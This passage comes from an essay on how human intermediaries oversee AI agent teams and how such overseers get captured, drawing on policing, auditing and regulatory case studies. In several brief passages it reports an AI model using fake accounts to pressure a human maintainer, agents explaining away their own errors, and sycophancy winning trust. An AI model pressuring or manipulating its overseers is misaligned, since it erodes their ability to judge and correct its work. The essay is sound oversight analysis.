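Waardenburg divides what followed into three roles, with problems in each leading to the next. At first the intelligence officers were messengers. They clicked through 168 time slots a week and typed every forecast into a document, because they feared omitting one that later came true. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The officers then became interpreters and tried to find out why the model coloured a particular square. If a forecast was based on past burglaries, they could suggest sending a patrol, but if it was based on the wealth of the residents, it might be better to warn people to improve their locks. The data scientists sent them the list of variables but couldn't tell them which ones had produced a given forecast, so the officers worked out part of the answer from police records. When residents had been out all day, a burglary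 report gave a range such as 08:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that the model counted only the start. This would explain why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. They suggested another method, but the data scientists rejected it. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars weren't allowed, the lead data scientist replied that the place was a parking area.

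The officers had more success with the managers, who asked for as little as possible. They cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time slots to five, and from 56 locations to two. They added details such as outdated locks or the name of a possible suspect, and removed forecasts that made no sense to them, including burglary forecasts for places with no burglary the week before. That last rule is questionable, because forecasts are most useful for places where people wouldn't already have looked. Sometimes the officers chose for variety. Waardenburg and colleagues watched two of them pick two unfamiliar hotspots over the usual ones because they thought the patrols would get bored.

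In the end the officers became curators who no longer needed the algorithm to choose what to show. Their local IT desk built them an Excel tool that sorted past police reports and calculated likely times from the whole time range in each one. They could see how the tool reached its results, though it made no predictions. They decided what the problem was from their own data and sometimes checked CAS afterwards to see if its output matched. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," one of them said. Managers received one slide with a short piece of advice and no source, and usually sent patrols accordingly.

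### Why nobody noticed

The managers never learned of the substitution. They had asked for brief advice and showed no interest in where it came from. They looked at their phones during the presentations, then followed the recommendations anyway. The head of the intelligence department told staff to keep the choice of tools away from the managers, who only needed a clear recommendation. He seems to have thought he was sparing busy people a technical matter.

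The data scientists could have recognised that the advice no longer matched the forecasts, but they worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and rarely spoke to the managers. Nobody was assigned to compare the advice with the forecasts, and the data scientists still believed that the officers were making the forecasts meaningful.

Good results also discouraged questions. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year while the officers were still interpreting forecasts, and the station won a national award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, although Waardenburg notes that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime.

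The police officers who received the advice grew more confident in the algorithm. One had heard how many variables it used and concluded that "that machine must really be a monster". Another considered the neighbourhood officer's view subjective and thought the data might point to something else. At one briefing, the slide named a suspect whom an intelligence officer had found in the databases and added by hand. Several colleagues objected that the suspect was a much more serious criminal than the forecast of public nuisance implied. The commander replied that the information came from the intelligence department, so there must be a reasonable link, and the discussion ended. Waardenburg and colleagues think that everyone mistook the intermediaries' judgement for part of the machine's output, which made the machine look better than it was.

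The intelligence officers may well have made better recommendations than the model, and some of their complaints about it were sensible. But no one could check, because the police had no record of which recommendations came from CAS and which from the officers. The study also covers only one station, though towards the end Waardenburg heard intelligence officers from other stations agree that the forecasts needed replacing.

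An intermediary overseeing AI agents would have less excuse for giving up on the source, but would be about as tempted to do so. Agents leave logs and can answer questions, which CAS could not do, although their explanations aren't always accurate. Suppose an agent's sales forecast is poor every Monday and the intermediary quietly rewrites it. The principal sees a good forecast under the agent's name, decides that the agent is reliable and lets it order stock on its own. The corrections were useful, but hiding them led to a worse decision about the agent and would leave the engineer with no reason to repair the fault.

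### What a relay can add

Information theory puts a limit on what any relay can do. Let X be what actually happened, Y the agents' log and Z the intermediary's report. If the intermediary knows about X only through the log, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. This result, called the data-processing inequality, means that the report can't contain more information about what happened than the log did, however clever the intermediary is.

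Suppose exactly one of 20 agents failed last night, each equally likely, and the log identifies it. The log then provides about 4.3 bits of information. If the agents are split evenly among four departments and the intermediary reports only which department has the problem, the principal receives 2 bits and cannot work out the other 2.3 from the report.

The inequality applies only to a relay with no source of its own, and intermediaries often have other useful sources. An intermediary who knows that the sales director agreed a discount by telephone can recognise a faulty invoice that looks correct in every log. The Dutch officers had police databases, so their advice could in principle have contained more information about the next burglary than the forecasts did.

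A relay with no knowledge of their own to add can still help, because the principal won't read the whole log. The five agents that answered a trivia question produced 7,230 words. A principal with four minutes will read about 1,000 of them. A one-paragraph summary of all 7,230 words contains less than the log, but the principal may learn far more from it than from those 1,000 words. If the principal has time to read everything, the summary is at best harmless.

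### Why a blurred message can be more honest

So far the log has stayed the same no matter who reads it, but people adjust what they say to what they expect the listener to do. When they do, an intermediary who deliberately makes the message less precise can leave the receiver better informed.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action and wants it to equal that number. The sender wants it somewhat higher, and can say anything without penalty. An example is a sales department that knows what share of the advertising budget it needs next month and always wants 0.2 more than that.

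If the finance director believed exact figures, the department would add 0.2 to each one, so only a rough statement is credible. With a bias of 0.2, the department can credibly say at most whether its need is below or above 0.1. The director responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.05 for "low" and 0.55 for "high". The line has to be as low as 0.1 because a department that needs 0.15, for example, wants 0.35 and would say "high", since 0.55 is closer to 0.35 than 0.05 is.

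*Mediation, Arbitration and Negotiation* (Maria Goltsman, Johannes Hörner and colleagues, 2009) works out the most that a neutral mediator between them can achieve. One rule that reaches this limit is simple enough to follow by hand. Under this rule, which everybody knows, the department tells the mediator whether its need is "low" (below 0.2) or "high" (above 0.2). The mediator passes on every "low" unchanged, but changes one "high" in 16, chosen at random, to "low".

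Because "low" now sometimes comes from a department with a large need, the director's best response to it rises to 0.2. The best response to "high" is 0.6. The department that needs 0.15 and wants 0.35 is now better off reporting a low need, since 0.2 is closer to 0.35 than 0.6 is. Blurring reduces what departments lose by answering honestly, so more of them do.

| Arrangement | Dividing line | Receiver's action | Expected squared error |
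|---|---|---|---|
| No message | none | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Direct talk | 0.1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| Best neutral mediator | 0.2 | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.053 |

When the department talks directly to the director, its statement contains about 0.47 bits of information about its true need. With the mediator, the statement contains 0.72 bits, of which 0.54 reach the director. The mediator loses some information, but the director still learns more because the department reveals more to begin with, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

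The gain is modest, about 12% of the remaining error, and it depends on a mediator who has no preference about the outcome and sticks to the rule. Maxim Ivanov (2010) showed in *Communication via a Strategic Mediator* that a mediator with the right interests of their own can do equally well. In the budget example, this would be someone who wants 0.2 less than the director does, such as a cost controller. On hearing "high", the controller expects a need of 0.6 and so wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two possible actions. The controller is therefore indifferent between the two messages and willing to mix them. But they also have no reason to blur one message in 16 rather than one in five, so the arrangement looks fragile.

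*Hierarchical Cheap Talk*, by Attila Ambrus, Eduardo Azevedo and Yuichiro Kamada (2013), is less encouraging. It studies chains of people who all want to influence the final decision. Adding intermediaries can convey more information than direct talk only if someone in the chain randomises their messages. Without randomisation, an intermediary's own bias can make communication worse. Randomising would be hard to adopt in practice, because few employees or principals would want reports to be deliberately false one time in 16.

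In agent teams, this lesson applies more to staff than to agents. An agent's actions leave records that others can check, so the principal doesn't have to depend on its word. But staff know things that no log contains, such as how often they skip a check. The employees who wouldn't tell managers how many hours AI saved them might have told an intermediary who passed on only a total for the department. Reporting totals without names makes the message less precise, much as the mediator's rule does, and nobody has to lie. However, the principal can't find out who needs help.

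### Keeping the evidence within reach

The remedies try to let the principal see more than the report without reading everything. Giving the principal access to the raw logs is the easiest, but it probably achieves little by itself. The Dutch managers, for example, could have looked at the map at any time. Access becomes more useful if each finding in a report links to the log line it is based on, so that checking takes a minute. Even then, the links help only with what the intermediary chose to report, and only if the principal has enough doubt to follow them.

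Separating observation from judgement in reports directly addresses uncertainty absorption. In each entry, the intermediary might record what they saw ("12 of 300 invoices opened, all correct"), what they concluded ("probably no general fault") and how sure they are. They should also record whether they or the agents drew the conclusion, which would have exposed the substitution in the Dutch police. The experiment with voice messages suggests that such prompts work, since an on-screen reminder was enough to restore the balance. Over months, though, people may start filling in the entries by habit.

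Longer reports also take time away from checking. In the 20-agent example, perfect reporting would raise the share of faults corrected from 18% to 22.5%. But if the extra writing cut the share of actions examined from 50% to 40%, the share of faults corrected would be 18% again (0.4 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.75). A firm should therefore keep the form short, and perhaps require it only for findings that could change a decision.

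A second channel, or bypass, lets information reach the principal without going through the intermediary. The US State Department's Dissent Channel, for example, has let diplomats send policy disagreements directly to the department's leaders since 1971. In July 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The warning reached Washington about a month before Kabul fell, which shows that getting a message through a bypass doesn't guarantee an adequate response.

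The people who use an agent team's work are the obvious second source, but the choice among them should depend on their biases. In the model Vijay Krishna and John Morgan present in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision-maker who has heard one biased expert always gains by also consulting another who is biased in the opposite direction, but never gains if both lean the same way. If the intermediary and the sales team both want the sales agents to look successful, the sales team is a poor check, and the finance clerk who handles customers' refunds would be a better one.

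If everyone bypasses the intermediary and reports everything directly to the principal, the principal will be overloaded again. A reasonable rule would limit direct reports to serious faults and to problems that someone raised with the intermediary without getting an answer within a few days. Monitoring software could also send the principal a small random sample of its flags, along with what the intermediary did about each one. Reviewing the sample would take little time, and the intermediary would know that any flag might be included.

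Spot checks by the principal work best when they compare the intermediary's report with a sample of notes that the intermediary made as each suspected fault came up. Checking actions picked at random from the log is a slower way to test reporting, because 99 in 100 are sound. If a fifth of the findings are lost or changed beyond recognition before they reach the report, a check of ten notes has an 89% chance of turning up at least one of these. The intermediary in the example recognises 1.2 faults a day, so ten notes cover less than two working weeks. The check cannot find faults that the intermediary never recognised, such as a hidden error of method in an analysis.

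If a firm can adopt only two of these remedies, the short form and the comparison of notes are probably the best choices, since neither depends on the principal already being suspicious. The bypass matters most when the intermediary has a reason to hide something. No one seems to have tested any of these remedies on agent teams.

### A test for agent teams

A useful experiment would give several principals the same day's work by the same agents, with planted faults. The log would contain conclusive evidence of some faults and weak evidence of others. One group would spend an hour reading the logs, another would spend it on an intermediary's ordinary report, and a third on a report that separates observation from judgement. A fourth would also hear from a user of the agents' work.

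Counting the faults that each group decides to correct would show whether the summary helps more than its omissions hurt. The researchers should also check whether principals act more often on strong evidence than on weak. If they act equally often on both, the intermediary has failed to pass on how uncertain the evidence is, even if the total number of corrections is high. Half of the intermediaries could come from the firm and half from outside, to separate the effect of selecting information from the effect of local knowledge. The data-processing inequality implies that outsiders can help only by saving the principal time, so their advantage should disappear when the principals have all day to read.

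Intelligence officers in the Dutch police took years to become curators, a change that a one-day experiment would have missed. Detecting such drift requires keeping every agent's original output alongside what the principal received. Once a month, someone from outside the team could take 50 of the intermediary's recommendations and sort them into those that came from the agents, those the intermediary had changed, and those the intermediary had come up with alone. A rising share in the last group isn't necessarily bad, because the intermediary may know better than the agents. But with this check, the principal would know whose judgement they were following and could test it against the agents' own.

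## Whose side the intermediary takes

An intermediary can recognise a fault, know how to report it and still have a reason to keep quiet. The business unit that uses the agents' work wants it delivered on time. The intermediary may want to remain the only person who understands the agents. The agents produce fluent, agreeable text that can win over the intermediary. Any of these can lead to capture, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

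### A sales department with a deadline

Suppose a sales department's agents have prepared 500 renewal offers for the last day of the quarter. The day before, the intermediary finds that some of the discounts break company policy. Reporting this would delay the whole batch, and the department would miss its target. The head of sales writes the intermediary's annual review, and the intermediary will need the sales staff's help next week to understand another log. Even if nobody asks the intermediary to keep quiet, they may decide that the discounts are a minor matter and mention them only after the offers have gone out.

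Katz and Tushman's laboratory research gave a reason to seat an intermediary among the people who use the agents' work, since that is where the intermediary learns what the work means. But sitting there also makes it easier for the intermediary to treat the department's deadlines as their own.

Credit rating agencies provide some evidence of this pressure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency, where a business-oriented team rated bundles of debt and a separate team monitored the ratings. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements helped predict later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings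 of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies had more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but both suggest that the principal, rather than the head of sales, should set the intermediary's pay and write their review.

### The value of being the only link

The sociologist Ronald Burt calls a gap between two groups that don't talk to each other a "structural hole", and a person who bridges it a broker. For *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Burt studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. Managers whose contacts belonged to otherwise separate groups were paid more and got better performance reviews, and senior managers thought more highly of their ideas. But a broker's advantage shrinks if the two groups start talking directly.

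Burt measures this with a quantity called constraint, which is low when a person's contacts don't know one another:

constraint = sum over all contacts of (direct share + indirect share)²

The direct share is the proportion of the intermediary's contact time that goes to a person. The indirect share is the extra connection to that person through the intermediary's other contacts. If an intermediary divides their time equally between the principal and a sales team, who never speak to each other, constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the principal and the sales team begin to talk, and each spends half of their contact time on the other, each indirect share becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Constraint then more than doubles, to 0.75² + 0.75², or about 1.1.

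An intermediary who teaches users to read the logs is making this kind of introduction. The firm gains, but the intermediary loses some influence and perhaps, eventually, their job. They may respond by answering users' questions without showing them where to look, or by keeping notes that nobody else can follow. They needn't do this deliberately. The Dutch intelligence officers seem to have become influential largely because nobody asked where their advice came from.

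Some brokers introduce people to each other rather than keep them apart. David Obstfeld found in *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation* (2005) that engineers at a carmaker who tended to introduce colleagues were more involved in innovation. A firm can make such introductions part of the intermediary's job and judge the intermediary partly by how much users can do without help. It can also have the intermediary take two consecutive weeks of leave each year. American bank regulators recommend this for staff in sensitive posts because many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. A substitute who runs the agent team during those weeks would find out which tasks depend on the intermediary.

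### The price of an honest report

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) works out what it costs to stop a supervisor from hiding evidence. The model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent, which is the economists' term for whoever does the work, such as a human contractor.

A job costs the contractor $60,000 when conditions are easy and $100,000 when they are hard, and both are equally likely. Only the contractor knows which it is. The principal needs the job done either way and so pays $100,000, which leaves the contractor with $40,000 whenever conditions are easy. The principal then sends a supervisor who, when conditions are easy, finds proof of this half the time. The supervisor can hide the proof but can't forge it. If the supervisor always hands it over, the principal pays $60,000 on one job in four, and the average payment falls to $90,000.

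However, the contractor loses $40,000 every time the proof comes out, and would give the supervisor up to that amount to hide it. The principal can prevent this only by offering at least as much:

reward for reporting ≥ gain from hiding

With a reward of $40,000, the principal pays $100,000 in total even when there is proof. The supervisor then saves the principal nothing.

| Arrangement | Total payment when there is proof | Average cost per job, without the supervisor's salary |
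|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | $100,000 |
| Supervisor who never hides proof | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Supervisor who could receive the full $40,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Supervisor who could receive only half of it | $80,000 | $95,000 |

The last row accounts for the waste in secret favours. If the contractor has to spend $2 to give the supervisor something worth $1, a reward of $20,000 is enough. The principal can also restore the full saving by cutting the supervisor's salary by the average reward, which is $10,000 a job if $40,000 is paid on one job in four. But the supervisor's income then depends heavily on luck, and Tirole assumes that supervisors dislike risk and want compensation for it.

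Another option in the model is to reduce what the contractor has at stake, and this may be the most practical lesson for a firm with an agent team. A head of sales who would lose a quarter's bonus over a single late batch of offers has a strong reason to pressure the intermediary. That reason mostly disappears if the firm excuses delays that an honest report causes.

Checking the supervisor's work adds another term:

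reward for reporting + chance of discovery × penalty ≥ gain from hiding

Suppose staying silent earns an intermediary goodwill and an easier week, together worth $1,000. The firm could pay $1,000 for the report. Or it could check often enough to have a 20% chance of discovering the silence, and penalize the intermediary $5,000 if it does, for example by withholding a bonus. Duflo and colleagues cite an argument by Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974) that better-paid overseers are less corrupt if somebody is watching them, because they have more to lose.

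Paying a bounty for each fault reported would be a mistake. Tirole's supervisor can't forge evidence, but an intermediary often writes the agents' instructions, and careless instructions would produce plenty of faults to report. An intermediary can also report doubtful cases as faults. In the invented 20-agent example, the intermediary already suspects about ten sound actions a day. Rewarding accuracy, as measured by someone else, is safer.

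### What agents offer in place of money

An intermediary can gain by approving AI agents' work even though the agents have no money to offer and, as far as anyone knows, usually no wish to buy silence. The gain enters Tirole's inequality in the same way whether or not anyone intended it.

The most obvious benefit of approving an action is speed, because approval takes seconds and shortens the queue, while questioning the action can take half an hour. Credit for output also matters, because if the firm judged intermediaries by the business results that Srinivasan and Wei want them to measure, every fault they reported would make their own record look worse.

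*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which about 1,600 people received advice on personal conflicts from an AI model. When the model took their side, people rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An agent's compliments on the intermediary's instructions might have a similar effect, though no one seems to have tested this on people who oversee agents all day.

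The most serious problem is probably that intermediaries depend on the agents' explanations. An intermediary who finds a strange total in a spreadsheet can reconstruct the calculation or ask the agent about it. Asking is much quicker, and the answer usually sounds reasonable. But the agent is then explaining away its own mistake to the person who is supposed to judge it. The professional analysts in Anthropic's trial usually chose whichever option the agent favoured. An intermediary who is that easy to persuade gives the principal little protection, even if, like these analysts, they have not been captured in the sense of serving anyone's interests.

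An intermediary could open the file and write down a judgement before asking the agent for its account. Some evidence suggests this may help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions about nutrition with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People followed its wrong advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by choosing an answer before they saw the system's, but they liked these designs least. Writing down a judgement first also takes longer, so the firm would have to allow for fewer checks per day.

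Agents can also apply pressure more actively. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a model under test had used fake accounts to pressure the human maintainer of a software project. An intermediary who receives several messages urging approval should therefore confirm that they came from people, through a channel the agents can't write to. Most capture by agents, though, will probably happen because the intermediary grows used to agreeing with them, which leaves no secret deal for an investigator to find.

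### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest causal evidence on captured overseers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures emissions to air and water, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reports. But plants told Duflo and colleagues they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. Taking the required measurements cost far more, so some auditors evidently hadn't taken them.

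Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this type of audit. A random half kept the old system, and the other half got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of about 24,000.
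- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

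The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system to see how honest its auditors were. The auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
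|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. It also cut the average gap between auditors' readings and the back-checks by about 70%. Some false reporting continued, as the table shows.

The same audit firm reported differently depending on who had hired it. Several firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, so the new system attracting more honest auditors is unlikely to explain the difference. Duflo and colleagues note that some psychologists consider it impossible for auditors to stay impartial once they are closely involved with a client. But changing the auditors' pay and supervision made too much difference for closeness alone to determine what they reported.

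Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator saves for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants. More honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had usually ignored them.

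The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most. The researchers had too few plants to test each one separately, and thought some would fail alone. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, whoever paid the fee. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

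Unlike these auditors, who measured known pollutants against fixed limits, an intermediary works for the principal from the start, attends every day and judges many kinds of fault. But an intermediary is easier to check in one respect, because a second reader can examine exactly the same log the intermediary saw, whereas smoke has to be measured again on another day.

Most of the work the intermediary checks will be sound, so repeating a check will often reveal little about the intermediary. In Gujarat, every plant emitted something, so each back-check gave a useful comparison. In the 20-agent example, repeating 20% of the intermediary's checks would take a second person more than an hour and a half a day and cover only about two real faults a week. Planting faults would be quicker and has some theoretical support. Duflo and colleagues cite David Rahman (2012), who proposed that a principal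 should secretly change something at random and see whether the monitor reports it. Pollution in Gujarat varied enough by itself to make this unnecessary.

### Living with the people they watch

Boeing employees have long certified parts of the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The FAA used to appoint these engineers and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed them, and they reported to the FAA through a unit inside the company. They knew the aircraft far better than most officials could, but their salaries and careers depended on Boeing.

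In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a US House of Representatives committee, found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had raised concerns inside the company but had not passed them to the regulator. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Having Boeing employees act for the FAA was only one of many failures behind the crashes, and nobody can say whether engineers with more independence would have prevented them.

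Congress then required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal to interfere with their work. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA in 2024 found that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. Formal independence evidently doesn't help much if the people being overseen control the overseer's income. An intermediary on a department's payroll is in much the same position.

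Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at American nuclear power plants. They work there every day and can walk in on a repair without notice, but the commission pays them and decides where they go next. They can normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

This protects them from the plant's managers but not from forming a favourable opinion of the plant. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors. According to a 2004 review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, one reason the commission missed the problem was that it considered the operator a good performer and so carried out fewer inspections and asked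 fewer questions. An intermediary may likewise become less vigilant about agents that have worked well for months.

Resident bank examiners have an office inside a large bank and follow its business throughout the year. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed the work of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the biggest banks before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One person told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job, so rotating examiners every few years would have come far too late to prevent it.

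Another natural experiment shows that rotation can still reveal leniency. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that both gave the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. The paper attributed the leniency largely to concern for the local economy and found no support for the idea that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. This is closer to the sales department's influence on an intermediary than to bribery, because the supervisors sympathised with people who would suffer from a harsh decision.

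Distance can also weaken oversight. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many experienced staff quit rather than move. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that the institutions were then examined less, took more risks and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. Part of the harm came from having fewer examiners, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of losing their local knowledge.

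The detection chain gives a rough way to weigh the two. In the 20-agent example, suppose a new intermediary recognises only 40% of the faults they examine but reports 90% of those, because they feel no obligation to anyone involved. A veteran recognises 65%. Replacing the veteran helps only if the veteran reports less than about 55% of what they recognise, since 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 and 0.36 ÷ 0.65 is about 0.55. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why frequent rotation can do more harm than good. A firm that suspects capture could keep the veteran, have a newcomer cover the team for two weeks, and compare what each reported. This resembles the alternating bank supervisors and loses much less knowledge than a permanent move.

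### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began trying a similar arrangement in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic can't share everything about its safety work with the public, partly because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. It wants METR to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

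Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays METR nothing for this work and that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees. Anthropic compares the evaluators to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified.

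Two publications from 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, give an early idea of how such redaction rights work. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, a wider right than the one it described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that evidence was missing.

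METR also disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A completely captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish such a disagreement, though readers can't fully check either side's reasoning without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

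Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also take back any authority METR has over it. Refusing the company's money therefore removes one source of influence, but the friendships remain and access still depends on the company's goodwill.

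OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will send a team of six to the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions. OpenAI may request that confidential information be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so.

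Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee of the foundation linked to OpenAI will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

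| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can still disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (October terms) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
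| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined |

Access to people may matter as much as access to records. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. Von Arx believes outsiders learn from employees what they are missing. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

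These evaluators watch laboratories, and their job is closer to an auditor's than to an intermediary's. An intermediary usually has less protection, because the firm can reassign its own employee without anyone outside noticing. The evaluators' secrecy problem mostly doesn't apply to intermediaries, since a principal is normally entitled to see everything its own agents do.

The right to disclose interference also suits intermediaries well. If the head of sales can comment on the intermediary's report before it reaches the principal, the report should show what changed and why, and the principal should be able to read the original version. The intermediary could also keep a list of the logs, systems and people they asked for and didn't get. These rules take almost no effort and make pressure on the intermediary visible. But they can't reveal that an intermediary has stopped asking difficult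 questions, and the principal has to be willing to act on what they do reveal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence the company's decisions.

### Which safeguards to try first

A firm that wants to follow the best evidence should copy as much of the Gujarat package as it can. The principal, or someone else outside the business unit, would choose the intermediary, pay them and write their review. A second person would check a random sample of their judgements, and any bonus would depend on accuracy. A firm with several agent teams could assign intermediaries to them at random, so that no department could pick a lenient one. The trial tested these measures as a package, so the firm should adopt them together.

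A small firm with only one person who understands the agents and one department that uses them can still have the principal write the review and plant a few faults each month. Having the intermediary record a judgement before reading the agent's explanation also has experimental support, though from a much simpler task. The evidence on rotation is mixed. The three-year limit in Gujarat did not prevent widespread false reporting, while alternating bank supervisors exposed differences that a single supervisor would have hidden. OpenAI also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. These are sensible precautions in case an evaluator hopes for a job at the company, but there is little evidence of how well they work.

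An experiment could separate the effects of the measures that the Gujarat trial had to combine. Researchers would randomly decide whether the business unit or the principal sets each intermediary's pay and reviews their performance, and whether a second person checks their work. They would then plant pairs of faults, one easy to correct and the other with a correction that would delay something the business unit badly wants. People with no stake in the work could confirm beforehand that both faults in each pair are equally hard to recognise.

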